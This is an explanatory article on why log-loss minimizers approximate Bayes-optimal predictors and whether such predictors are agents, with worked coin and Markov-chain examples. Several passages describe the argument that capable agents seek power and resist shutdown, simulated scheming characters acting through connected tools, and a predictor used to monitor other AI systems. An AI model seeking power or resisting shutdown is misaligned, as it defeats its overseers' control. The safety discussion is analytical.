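# Log-loss minimizers as approximate Bayes-optimal predictors, and whether such predictors are agents

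## Next-token prediction, log loss and the idea of an agent

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each word or part of a word that could come next. Developers build large language models by training a neural network on an enormous body of text. They score the network by log loss, a penalty that is larger the less probability the network gave to what the text contains. It follows from probability theory that the best possible score goes to the predictor whose forecasts match the true probabilities in the data, which are also the forecasts of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. It is disputed whether a system close to that ideal is an agent in the decision-theoretic sense.

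Some of the dispute comes from using "language model" in two senses. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in *Speech and Language Processing* that people use the term for the assistant that chats with them and carries out tasks, but technically it means only a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones. The argument about log loss concerns the technical sense.

### Predicting a text one token at a time

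Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most common English words are single tokens. Words in other languages often take more than one, and Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a 12-word German sentence.

Their running example begins "So long and thanks for". A toy model with only four candidates gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Suppose "all" comes next. The model then makes a new prediction from the longer text and gives "the" 0.77. Multiplying the two numbers gives the probability of the continuation "all the", about 0.34. The chain rule of probability extends this to a text of any length:

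P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". The rule is exact, so a system that only predicts the next token implicitly assigns a probability to every whole text. Reading left to right is a convention, and *Thinking into the Future* (2026) notes that the same joint probability can be split up in other ways.

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, resembles a guessing game that the mathematician Claude Shannon ran in 1951. People guessed a hidden passage letter by letter, and after a wrong guess they learned the right letter and continued from the correct text. In pretraining, the network produces probabilities for the next token. The training program then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its computation, to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. The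 next prediction starts from the true text, whatever the network predicted. This is called teacher forcing, which *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) credits to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser. Several arguments about agency rely on the fact that, under teacher forcing, a network's predictions never become part of its own input.

### Log loss, entropy and KL divergence

If a predictor gave probability q(x) to the outcome x that occurred, its log loss is −log q(x), measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The loss is 0 if the outcome was given probability 1, 1 bit if it was given 1/2, 2 bits if it was given 1/4, and infinite if it was given 0. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the losses along a text add up. For example, the loss is 1.18 bits on "all" and 0.38 bits on "the", which add up to 1.56 bits, the same as the loss on the pair treated as a single outcome.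 Developers usually report the average loss per token.

To see how the penalty behaves, suppose that a town has a 75% chance of rain each day, independently of other days, and that a forecaster announces the same chance of rain every morning.

| Announced chance of rain | Loss on a wet day (bits) | Loss on a dry day (bits) | Average loss (bits) | Excess loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.189 |
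| 75% | 0.415 | 2.000 | 0.811 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.074 | 4.322 | 1.136 | 0.325 |

The forecaster who announces 95% is right that rain is likely and still scores worse than one who knows nothing and announces 50%, because the occasional dry day is so expensive. Announcing 75% gives the lowest average. It still costs 0.811 bits a day, since the weather really is uncertain. This unavoidable part is the entropy of the distribution p that generates the outcomes:

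H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Anything a forecaster pays above the entropy is excess loss, the last column of the table. It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the true distribution p to the forecast q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls −log q(x) the "surprise" of an observer with beliefs q. KL divergence is then the mean extra surprise of someone who believes q when the data follow p. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is also asymmetric, since predicting 95% for an event whose true probability is 75% adds 0.325 bits of mean surprise, while the reverse adds 0.208 bits.

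Levine explains that a language model's expected log loss is the entropy of human writing plus the KL divergence from the true distribution of that writing to the model's distribution. Training can reduce only the divergence. The loss alone therefore does not show how close a model is to the ideal, because nobody knows exactly how much of the loss is entropy.

### Prior, posterior and the averaged forecast

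The forecaster in the rain example needed only one number. A text predictor faces sequences from many different sources and has to infer the kind of source from the part of the sequence it has. Bayesian reasoning is the standard account of how to do this.

Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads three times in four, and we have no reason to favour either possibility. We therefore give each a starting probability, or *prior*, of one half. The coin then lands heads twice. The probability of this result is 1/4 for the fair coin and 9/16 for the weighted one. These are the *likelihoods*, which measure how well each hypothesis accounts for the data. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the *posterior*, which is about 0.31 for the fair coin and 0.69 for the weighted one. To forecast the third toss, a Bayesian averages the two coins'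 predictions, weighted by the posterior, rather than using only the more probable coin. This average is the *posterior predictive distribution*, and it gives heads a probability of about 0.67. More tosses shift the posterior towards the true coin, and the forecast changes accordingly.

The latent task is the hidden variable that determines how a sequence is generated, here the type of coin. For a piece of writing, it might be the author, the language or the topic. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes an unusually clean case, in which a network trains only on artificial data. A program draws a new synthetic language for every training sequence and never reveals it, so the network can lower its loss only by inferring the language from the tokens so far. The loss-minimizing forecast weights each possible language by how well it explains those tokens, then averages the languages' predictions.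 The prior here is known, because it is the distribution from which the program draws languages. Ordinary web text doesn't come with a list of its sources, so saying that a language model has a "prior" over authors or topics is an interpretation that needs evidence.

A Bayes-optimal predictor is one with the lowest expected loss under a given data distribution. Under log loss, it outputs the posterior predictive distribution, as the next section shows.

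### The function, its probabilities and the text it produces

People who argue about whether "the model" has goals often use the term interchangeably for the trained function, the probabilities it returns and the text that other software generates from those probabilities.

The trained function is the network with its weights fixed. It maps any context to a list of probabilities for the next token, and it does nothing between calls. Log loss scores these probabilities directly. A separate program generates text by drawing one token at random according to the probabilities, appending it to the context, and repeating the process with the new context until it reaches a stopping point. The resulting text is called a *rollout*. Shannon suggested this kind of sampling in 1948, long before neural networks could produce readable text with it.

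The sampling program can be set to always take the most probable token, which tends to produce dull and repetitive text. It can also adjust the probabilities using a number called the temperature. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 lowers it to 0.27. The same function can therefore produce quite different rollouts, and in plain sampling a random draw selects each token.

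During pretraining every context is real text, but in a rollout the context fills up with the function's own earlier tokens. *Thinking into the Future* attributes this mismatch to teacher forcing. The mismatch would not harm a perfect predictor because, by the chain rule, sampling from the true next-token probabilities produces whole texts with the same frequencies as the training distribution. An imperfect predictor can drift away from that distribution, since one odd token makes an odd context, and average loss on real text is weak evidence of how well the function predicts from such contexts.

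### Base models and post-trained models

A network that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues text, which may not answer the user's request. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early failure in which someone asked a GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That output is a sensible guess about what would follow such a line in a document such as a list of exercises.

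Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant through post-training, which shifts its outputs towards what they want. Instruction tuning still trains the network on log loss, but on a collection of instructions and good responses, so the network now approximates the distribution of those responses instead of general text. In preference alignment, people or other models rank alternative responses, and training raises the probability of the preferred ones. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards correct responses. These last two stages score responses by quality, whereas pretraining scores the model's probabilities by how well they fit existing text.

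The theorems about log loss therefore apply most directly to base models. They apply to an instruction-tuned model only with respect to the data it was fine-tuned on, and they do not carry over to a model trained with rewards for results. Evidence about whether a commercial assistant pursues goals is weak evidence about whether a pure predictor does, and vice versa.

### What decision theory means by an agent

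A decision-theoretic agent has options to choose among, beliefs about what each option would lead to, utilities that say how good each result would be, and a rule for choosing. The usual rule is to take the option with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o)

Here a is an option, o runs over the possible outcomes, P is the agent's belief and u its utility function.

Suppose someone in the rainy town believes the 75% forecast and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it is worth 6 whatever the weather, going without it on a dry day is worth 10, and getting soaked is worth 0. Going without has an expected utility of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so this person takes the umbrella. A neighbour with the same belief who rates a soaking at 8 gets 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 8 = 8.5 from going without, and leaves the umbrella at home. They act differently on the same forecast because the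 choice also depends on their utilities, which the forecast does not supply.

The classic reason for describing choosers this way is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine states in terms of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose someone can compare any two lotteries, has no circular preferences, does not abruptly reverse a preference when probabilities change slightly, and does not change a preference between two lotteries when both are mixed in equal proportion with a third. Then there is a utility function such that this person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The theorem concerns patterns of preference and does not require anything inside the chooser to calculate utilities. This, along with rival definitions of agency, leaves room for argument about which systems qualify as agents.

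Engineers use "agent" more loosely. Jurafsky and Martin define an agent as a large language model that can act by calling other programs, such as a search engine or a calendar. This requires only a small technical change, which is to add actions to the list of tokens the model can generate. Calling a system an agent in this sense leaves open whether the network inside it has beliefs and utilities of its own.

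### Three answers and what depends on them

One view is that the predictor is itself an agent whose options are the probabilities it could output and whose utility is negative log loss. A well-trained network outputs the probabilities that maximize this utility in expectation.

Another view is that the system is only a predictor. On this view, its outputs follow from the data and the prior, and nothing in it favours one state of the world over another or selects an output for its effects. For example, it can predict that a chess player will sacrifice a bishop without wanting the player to win.

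According to the remaining answer, the predictor is not an agent but can simulate agents. The best-known statement of this view is *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. It quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who compared the early language model GPT-3 to "a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents". Much human writing records people pursuing aims, so a good predictor of it will produce rollouts in which characters plan and persuade. The same network will just as readily continue the speech of a character with the opposite aims. This is compatible with the view that the network itself only predicts, but it places the practical risk in the simulated characters, since a scheming character can send emails if someone connects the rollout to an email account.

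The choice between these answers matters most to people who want to build safe AI from predictors. A familiar argument is that capable agents will tend to seek power and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. That argument would not apply to a system with no goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. Its core, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true, and its training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone acts on it. Ordinary software around the Predictor provides whatever agency the system needs.

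The Predictor also acts as a safety check on its own answers. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, where Bengio and several of the co-authors work, gives the example of a user asking whether certain steps would yield a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. The surrounding software then obtains an estimate of the harm that releasing this number would cause, compares it with the risk of withholding the answer, and blocks the release if the difference is too large. *AI Safety* (2026) describes using the Predictor to supervise other systems, for instance by forecasting the consequences when an AI agent proposes to install a software patch. A Predictor that favoured particular outcomes could bias these estimates and make the check of little use.

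Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor, under stated assumptions about the training process and about how rare dangerous Predictors are. The bound does not cover people misusing an honest Predictor, or honest errors from too little data or computing power. They do not extend their confidence to today's language models, because they think pretraining on raw human text plausibly leads a network to imitate human drives as well as human prose. Their design therefore records most text as evidence that somebody said something, to be explained rather than continued.

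## Why minimizing log loss targets the true conditional distribution

All three answers take it for granted that a well-trained predictor comes close to the true probabilities in its data. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Training texts come from a fixed probability distribution, and training lowers the network's average log loss on them.
2. Of all possible predictors, the one with the lowest expected log loss outputs the true probability of each next token given the context.
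3. If each text comes from a latent task drawn from a prior, that true probability is the posterior predictive distribution.
4. There is enough text for the average loss in training to stand in for the expected loss, the network is able to represent the best predictor, and training finds it.

The trained network therefore forecasts like an ideal Bayesian, at least on contexts that its training distribution produces. Steps 2 and 3 are mathematical results that hold for any kind of network, but steps 1 and 4 are assumptions about a particular training run and can be false.

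### The derivation

Take one context. Let p be the true distribution of the next token after it and q the predictor's forecast. The split of expected log loss into entropy and KL divergence takes one line:

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first equality only adds and subtracts the same quantity, Σ p(x) log p(x). Only the KL divergence depends on the forecast.

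That the divergence cannot be negative follows from the inequality ln t ≤ t − 1, which holds for every positive number t, with equality only at t = 1. Put t = q(x)/p(x) and average over the tokens that can occur:

−KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)] ≤ Σ p(x) [q(x)/p(x) − 1] = Σ q(x) − Σ p(x) ≤ 0

This is Gibbs' inequality. The two sides are equal only if q matches p on every token, so the true distribution p is the only forecast that minimizes expected loss.

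A language model has to forecast after many different contexts. Its overall expected loss weights each context c by the probability P(c) of meeting it:

expected loss = Σ P(c) · [H(p(·|c)) + KL(p(·|c)‖q(·|c))]

The best predictor therefore outputs p(next token | c) in every context c with P(c) above zero. The weights P(c) don't change this optimum, but they determine how much an error in each context adds to the expected loss of a near-optimal predictor.

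### How Bayes' rule enters through the data

Suppose a mint makes two kinds of coin in equal numbers. One kind lands heads with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8. To produce a training sequence, someone picks a coin at random, tosses it many times and records the results, but not the kind of coin. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) both report experiments with this pair of coins.

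Suppose a sequence begins heads, heads, tails. The 0.8 coin produces this with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and the 0.2 coin with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. Since the priors are equal, the posterior probability of the 0.8 coin is 0.128/0.160 = 0.8. The Bayesian probability of heads on the fourth toss is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Simple counting gives the same number. Take 20,000 sequences, half from each kind of coin. About 1,280 of the sequences from 0.8 coins open with heads, heads, tails, and so do about 320 of those from 0.2 coins. The next flip is heads in about 1,024 of the 1,280 and 64 of the 320, which makes 1,088 out of 1,600, or 0.68. A network that learns how often heads follows this opening will output the Bayesian forecast, although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it and the data don't identify the two kinds of coin.

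The same thing happens with any set of latent tasks θ. The probability of a context followed by x is the sum over tasks of P(θ) · P(c|θ) · P(x|θ, c). Dividing by P(c) turns the first two factors into the posterior, which gives

p(x | c) = Σ P(θ | c) · P(x | θ, c)

The predictor that minimizes expected log loss is the posterior predictive distribution. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, describe the training data as already filtered through Bayes' rule, because each next token is a random draw from this distribution given the tokens before it. Computing the distribution directly is usually intractable, so training instead fits a network to many draws from it, which is a regression problem. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, prove a version of the minimizer result for labelled examples and note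 that it holds for any architecture. The result identifies the best function but does not show whether a given network can represent or learn it.

Averaging over the coins gives a lower expected loss than assuming the likelier one. After heads, heads, tails, a forecaster who assumes the 0.8 coin gives heads a probability of 0.8 and has an expected loss of 0.962 bits. A forecaster who averages gives heads a probability of 0.68 and has an expected loss of 0.904 bits. The difference, about 0.058 bits, is the KL divergence between the two forecasts.

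The best forecast also depends on how often the mint makes coins of each bias. If it made coins of every bias equally often, the posterior predictive probability of heads would be (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), or 0.6 after the same three tosses. Feder and Urbanke compared the two Bayesian forecasters on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the total log loss was 2.29 bits lower for the forecaster whose prior contained only those two biases than for the one whose prior allowed any bias. A network learns its prior from the frequencies in its training data.

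When a context contains no relevant evidence, the forecast depends only on the prior. In *Spatial Induction Heads*, Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026) study grids of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours through a hidden random rule, new for every sequence. The optimal forecast comes from counting how often each state followed the same neighbourhood pattern earlier and adding a small constant to each count. If the pattern has not yet appeared, every state gets the same probability.

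### Why the choice of loss matters

Suppose the training loss were instead 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. After heads, heads, tails, the best guess is heads, which is wrong 32% of the time. Heads would still be the best guess if its probability were 0.51 or 0.99, so minimizing this 0–1 loss identifies only the most likely outcome. In the mint, the best guess is heads after one head, after two heads, and after two heads and a tail, but the best forecasts for heads are 0.68, 0.76 and 0.68. A network could make the best guess every time by tracking which side is ahead, without tracking how far ahead it is.

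Log loss penalizes errors throughout the predicted distribution, including in the probabilities of unlikely tokens. This matters for text because many different words can sensibly come next, and a rollout can sample any of them.

### Too little data, or too few tasks

Expected loss is an average over everything the source could produce, but training uses a finite sample. If only ten training sequences open with heads, heads, tails, and eight of them continue with heads, then a forecast of 0.8 for heads has the lowest loss on that sample, whatever the true probability is. The problem is extreme for text, because almost every long passage occurs only once. A predictor that has memorized a fixed collection of books and predicts each word with certainty gets the lowest possible loss on them, but is useless on anything else. Evidence that a network is approaching the true distribution therefore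 has to come from low loss on text from the same source that it never trained on.

A training set can also contain plenty of data but few tasks. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, contrast two priors. One covers a continuous range of tasks, such as every possible coin bias. The other covers only the finite set of tasks drawn for training. If training used three coins, with biases of 0.31, 0.55 and 0.72, then even with an endless supply of new tosses, the optimal predictor would be a Bayesian one whose prior gives zero probability to any other bias. A network that predicts well for coins of any bias departs from the optimum for its training distribution, even if its behavior looks sensible to us.

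The argument also assumes that the source stays the same. Feder and Urbanke write that when pretraining data are not fresh draws from a stable class of sources, there is no Bayesian predictor of this kind to imitate, and they expect the correspondence to break. Web text may not meet this assumption. A shuffled collection of documents has definite frequencies, so a best predictor for that collection exists. It is less clear that the collection is a sample from a fixed prior over authors and topics that next year's documents will share.

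### Models that cannot represent the best predictor

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang et al., 2023) gives two conditions for a trained network to behave Bayes-optimally. Some setting of its weights must produce the optimal predictions (realizability), and training must converge to that setting.

They also prove that flexibility alone does not guarantee realizability. Their theorem concerns memoryless models, whose forecast for each position in a sequence ignores everything that came earlier. In the mint, such a model has to give the same forecast for the fourth toss whether the first three were mostly heads or mostly tails. Its best forecast is 0.5, which gives a loss of 1 bit on every toss. A Bayesian learns from the earlier tosses which coin it is, so its loss per toss falls towards the coin's entropy of 0.72 bits. The same argument applies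 to a model that sees only a fixed number of recent tokens, although the excess loss can be small if the window is long.

Sometimes the predictor needs to remember very little. For the two coins, it needs only the number of heads minus the number of tails, because each head multiplies the odds on the 0.8 coin by four and each tail divides them by four. This difference is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that it keeps all the information from the past that is relevant to the forecast. Ortega and colleagues show that an optimal predictor can work by updating such a summary after every token, so that heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads lead to the same state. A comparable summary of half a novel would have to cover the plot, the characters and the style, and nobody knows how to write it down.

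If the true conditional distribution is not among the available predictors, minimizing log loss selects the available predictor with the smallest average KL divergence from it. That predictor may be an excellent approximation, but it need not be recognizably Bayesian.

### Training that stops short

The theorem describes the minimum of the loss, but training adjusts the weights in small steps and may stop well above that minimum. For example, Feder and Urbanke found that two-layer networks did slightly worse on one source than a Bayesian predictor that ignores the source's hidden structure, while larger networks with more training came close to the optimum.

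A weaker result assumes less about training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) considers adjusting a model by multiplying all its probabilities above some threshold by a common factor, then rescaling the results to sum to one. If such an adjustment would reduce the loss, the model is not even at a local minimum. Training should therefore remove this kind of systematic overconfidence or underconfidence from any model flexible enough to make the adjustment. The result is a form of *calibration*, meaning that predictions made with 70% confidence come true about 70% of the time.

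A calibrated predictor can still be far from optimal. Someone who predicts heads with probability 0.5 before every toss in the mint is perfectly calibrated, since half of all tosses are heads, but has learned nothing from the sequences. Finding that a base model is calibrated therefore supports the claim that log loss shapes its probabilities, but reveals little about how much of the available evidence the model uses.

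### Contexts outside the training distribution

The expected loss weights each context by its probability, so the predictor's outputs on contexts with probability zero don't affect the loss. The best predictor is therefore unique only on contexts with positive probability.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested how transformers continue strings that never occur in the training distribution. In their artificial language, every valid string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. No valid string begins with "abaa", because an a follows a b, so the training distribution does not determine how to continue it. The researchers trained a transformer on valid strings and then gave it invalid openings of eight letters. It completed 43.7% of them with equal numbers of a's and b's. They trained two more models with an additional loss on invalid openings, one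 with helpful examples and the other with poisoned examples. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but they differed widely in how often they kept the numbers equal. Something other than the loss on valid strings, such as the architecture or the training procedure, must therefore determine how a network continues invalid openings.

In practice few contexts are strictly impossible, but rare ones raise nearly the same problem. If a context turns up once in a million predictions and the network's forecast there is 10 bits worse than the best one, the average loss rises by only 0.00001 bits. Reizinger and colleagues prove a version of this for predictors that learn tasks from examples in the prompt. They start from a distribution whose optimal predictor learns this way, then construct another distribution, arbitrarily close to it in KL divergence, whose optimal predictor fails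 to do so on sufficiently long prompts. Such prompts are so improbable in ordinary text that the failure hardly affects the loss.

This limits what we can infer from a low loss about behaviour in unusual situations. For example, little in the training data may resemble a prompt which states that the model's output will control a power station. If that prompt has nonzero probability, the theorem gives the ideal forecast for it, but a small average excess loss does not show that a real network's forecast is close to that ideal.

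Even a perfect Bayesian predictor can do badly outside its training distribution. Suppose someone brings a fair coin to a forecaster who has seen only the mint's output. The forecaster will never assign any probability to a bias of 0.5, however many tosses follow, because the prior on that bias is zero and multiplying zero by any likelihood gives zero. The forecaster will usually be nearly sure of one of the two familiar coins and will occasionally switch to the other. The excess loss approaches 0.32 bits per toss.

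The same reasoning shows that prompting has limits. Genewein and colleagues consider an ideal predictor trained on coins whose biases are drawn uniformly. A suitable prompt can make it near-optimal for a single coin with bias 0.2, because enough tosses concentrate the posterior there. No prompt can make it optimal for sequences from the two-coin mint, because that would require a posterior with peaks at both 0.2 and 0.8, and a uniform prior always leads to a posterior with a single peak. Developers have to change the weights to make the predictor optimal for the mint.

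### What the text says and what is true

The "true" distribution in the theorem is the distribution that the text actually follows. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Flat Earth Society document claiming that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. If the context is clearly from such a document, the best next-token predictor gives that claim a high probability. A predictor that corrected the physics would have a higher loss.

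*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) distinguishes the distribution that a pretrained model assigns to continuations from an ideal distribution that represents correct reasoning about the prompt. It argues that frequent patterns in the training text can act as shortcuts, pulling the model towards a common continuation instead of the correct one. Excess log loss on the corpus does not measure the model's distance from the ideal distribution.

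Predicting what writers will say overlaps with predicting what is true when the writers are reliable. Someone predicting the end of a correct calculation or the next reading in a laboratory record will do better by working out the real answer. Elsewhere, even a well-calibrated predictor can produce falsehoods. Suppose a biography is about to give an obscure person's birthday, and nothing in the training data or the context indicates the date. The best forecast spreads probability over the whole year. When the sampling program picks one date, that date appears in the rollout as a fact, and it is almost certainly wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* concludes that a base model that never made such errors could not be calibrated.

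### Three objects that people call Bayesian

The word "Bayesian" is attached to three distinct objects in this debate. The mint illustrates each of them.

| Object | What is uncertain | Evidence | Example from the mint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional of the data source | The next token | The sequence so far | Heads has probability 0.68 after heads, heads, tails |
| Posterior over latent tasks | Which task produced this sequence | The sequence so far | The 0.8 coin has probability 0.8 |
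| Posterior over world models | How the source as a whole works | One finite dataset | How probable it is that the mint makes exactly two kinds of coin |

Minimizing log loss targets the data source's conditional distribution, whether or not the sequences have latent tasks. When they do, this conditional is an average of the tasks' predictions, weighted by the posterior over tasks. The network only has to output this average and need not represent the posterior internally. A table listing the correct forecast for every possible sequence of tosses would have zero excess loss without inferring anything. Feder and Urbanke therefore warn that agreement in loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior.

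A forecast also doesn't always reveal the posterior behind it. Before the first toss, the forecast probability of heads is 0.5 both for a mint that makes only fair coins and for the mint with two kinds of coin. After three heads in a row, it is still 0.5 for the first mint but 0.79 for the second. Aswadi and colleagues give a similar example with straight-line relationships in noisy data, where two posteriors with different shapes have the same average and so give identical point predictions. They conclude that comparing predictions cannot always identify what a network has inferred about the task.

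Approximating the posterior over world models is a different problem. Bengio and colleagues write this posterior as Pₙ = P₀(· | Dₙ), where P₀ is a prior over causal models of the world and Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n observations, and they distinguish it from the unknown true distribution, P*. Pₙ can be wrong if the dataset is small or misleading, and more computing power doesn't correct this, because it only brings their Predictor closer to Pₙ. Their safety argument is about predictors that approximate Pₙ.

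A Bayesian treatment of the network's weights would average the forecasts of many possible settings, giving more influence to those with a higher prior and a better fit to the data. Ordinary pretraining produces only one setting. Agarwal and colleagues state that their results concern the posterior over tasks within a sequence and do not imply a posterior over weights. So a network may make perfect inferences about which coin it is seeing, while its predictions reflect no uncertainty about whether its training data accurately represented the mint's coins.

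### Solomonoff's universal mixture

A Bayesian mixture predicts well only for the possibilities it includes, which suggests including as many as possible. Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to include every pattern a computer could generate.

The idea is appealing because of a simple bound. The two-coin forecaster gives any sequence at least half the probability that the 0.8 coin gives it, because that coin makes up half the mixture. A factor of one half is 1 bit of log loss, so over a sequence of any length, the forecaster's total loss is at most 1 bit more than that of someone who knew the coin from the start. In general, a mixture that gives hypothesis i a starting weight of w(i) loses at most −log w(i) more than that hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, applies this bound to a mixture over all computable probability distributions. On every possible sequence, that mixture's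 total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant.

Solomonoff's proposal gives simple patterns more weight. Ortega and colleagues describe feeding random bits to a universal computer as its program, so a program of length l has probability 2^−l. In their example, a fourth-degree polynomial fits the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 and continues it with 29, but a program that counts is shorter, so 5 is much more probable.

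No computer can run this predictor. The proof goes back to an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence of zeros and ones by always choosing a digit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The predictor then loses at least 1 bit at every step. The sequence is computable, because a program can run the predictor and pick each digit. A program that produces the sequence can also predict it with no loss. The first predictor's total loss therefore exceeds that program's by an amount that grows without limit, so the first predictor cannot be universal.

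Leonid Levin later made a version of Solomonoff's approach rigorous by weakening the requirement of computability. In that version, a computer can produce approximations that converge to each forecast, but there is no general way to know how close the current approximation is. Sterkenburg doubts that this rescues the approach as a practical ideal, because any computable rule for when to stop approximating gives a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it again. The forecasts also depend on which universal computer one starts with.

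Networks trained on log loss have a narrower target, namely the conditional distribution of their own training data. For some sources, including the two-coin mint, researchers can calculate that target exactly in a few lines of arithmetic, then measure how far a trained network is from it.

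## How close trained networks come to the Bayes-optimal predictor

Two early studies of this kind come from the AI laboratory DeepMind. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward, on short sequences of coin tosses. The ideal predictor for coins of unknown bias has to remember only the numbers of heads and tails so far. When they plotted the network's memory in two dimensions, its states formed almost the same grid as these pairs of counts. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, extended the test to ten prediction tasks and found the networks' forecasts virtually indistinguishable from exact Bayesian ones. They also trained a second network to translate between the recurrent network's memory and the Bayesian predictor's summary of the past. Translating the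 memory into the summary worked well, but the reverse sometimes failed, probably because the memory kept details that the summary leaves out, such as the order of the tosses.

### Sources with structure to discover

Feder and Urbanke built sources with more structure than a coin, which has a single hidden number. In these sources, seeing what follows one token can help predict what follows another. Each source other than the coins is a Markov chain, so the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. A table lists these probabilities, with one row for each current token. A program draws new tables for every sequence, so a network can learn only what all the sequences have in common.

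The baseline is a predictor called *informed Bayes*, which is given the family of sources and the prior, but not the tables that generated the sequence. No predictor has a lower expected loss when sources are drawn from that prior, so a transformer's excess loss is its loss minus that of informed Bayes.

In one family, each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of symbols, and the two symbols follow separate chains with eight states each. Given the pairing, a predictor can estimate two 8-by-8 tables instead of one 64-by-64 table. When every sequence used the same pairing, a two-layer transformer's excess loss was at most 0.124 bits per token at the settings tested, and a four-layer transformer's was below 0.05.

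A harder version has 16 tokens and a new pairing for every sequence. Informed Bayes averages over all 259,459,200 possible pairings. After 1,024 tokens, its loss is still 0.038 bits per token higher than that of a predictor given the pairing and the tables. Eight-layer transformers had a loss 0.040 bits higher than that predictor's, about 0.002 bits above informed Bayes. Two-layer transformers had a loss 0.13 to 0.15 bits higher, so they had found little or none of the hidden structure.

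In another family, all the rows favour the same tokens, much as some words are common after almost any other word. The favoured tokens differ from sequence to sequence. Eight-layer transformers came within 0.007 bits of informed Bayes on this family. When the researchers mixed three families and didn't reveal which one a sequence came from, four-layer transformers were within about 0.005 bits after four tokens.

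The largest models had an excess loss below 0.01 bits per token on the sources with hidden structure. For comparison, a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain when the true chance is 75% has an excess loss of 0.009 bits.

### Predicting the network's mistakes

Feder and Urbanke worked out how informed Bayes would behave in four further tests, then checked whether transformers behaved the same way. The transformers' weights stayed fixed, and neither predictor received any information about the test.

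One test randomly relabelled the 64 tokens in the family with the fixed pairing. If a predictor still reads each token as its old pair, the two halves no longer follow separate chains. Another test replaced the table for one or both chains after 256 tokens. Losses on two independent chains add up, so replacing both tables should increase the loss by twice as much as replacing one.

The other two tests used only the training families. When a token appears for the first time, the sequence contains no direct evidence of what tends to follow it. Earlier tokens still help predict the next one if all rows favour the same tokens, but otherwise the best forecast is uniform. When a token appears again, a predictor can raise the probability of whatever followed it before, which helps only if the order of tokens carries information. To measure the value of order, the researchers trained a second transformer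 on shuffled sequences and compared its loss on ordered sequences with that of the first.

| Test | Quantity, in bits per token | Informed Bayes | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled tokens | Extra loss compared with knowing the source | 2.237 in the long run, 2.299 after 1,024 tokens | 2.309 after 1,024 tokens |
| Both tables replaced | Extra loss caused by the change | 0.345, twice the cost of one change | 0.350 |
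| New token, no shared preferences | Saving over a uniform forecast | 0 | under 0.0005 |
| Repeated token | Saving from using the order, after 64 tokens | 0.262 | 0.263 |

On relabelled tokens, the transformer makes the same mistake as informed Bayes. The relabelled source is still an ordinary Markov chain, so a predictor that counted which token followed which would eventually learn it. Informed Bayes never learns it, because its prior gives zero probability to chains that don't split into two under the old pairing. It keeps losing more than two bits per token however long the sequence is, and the transformer lost almost exactly as much over the lengths tested.

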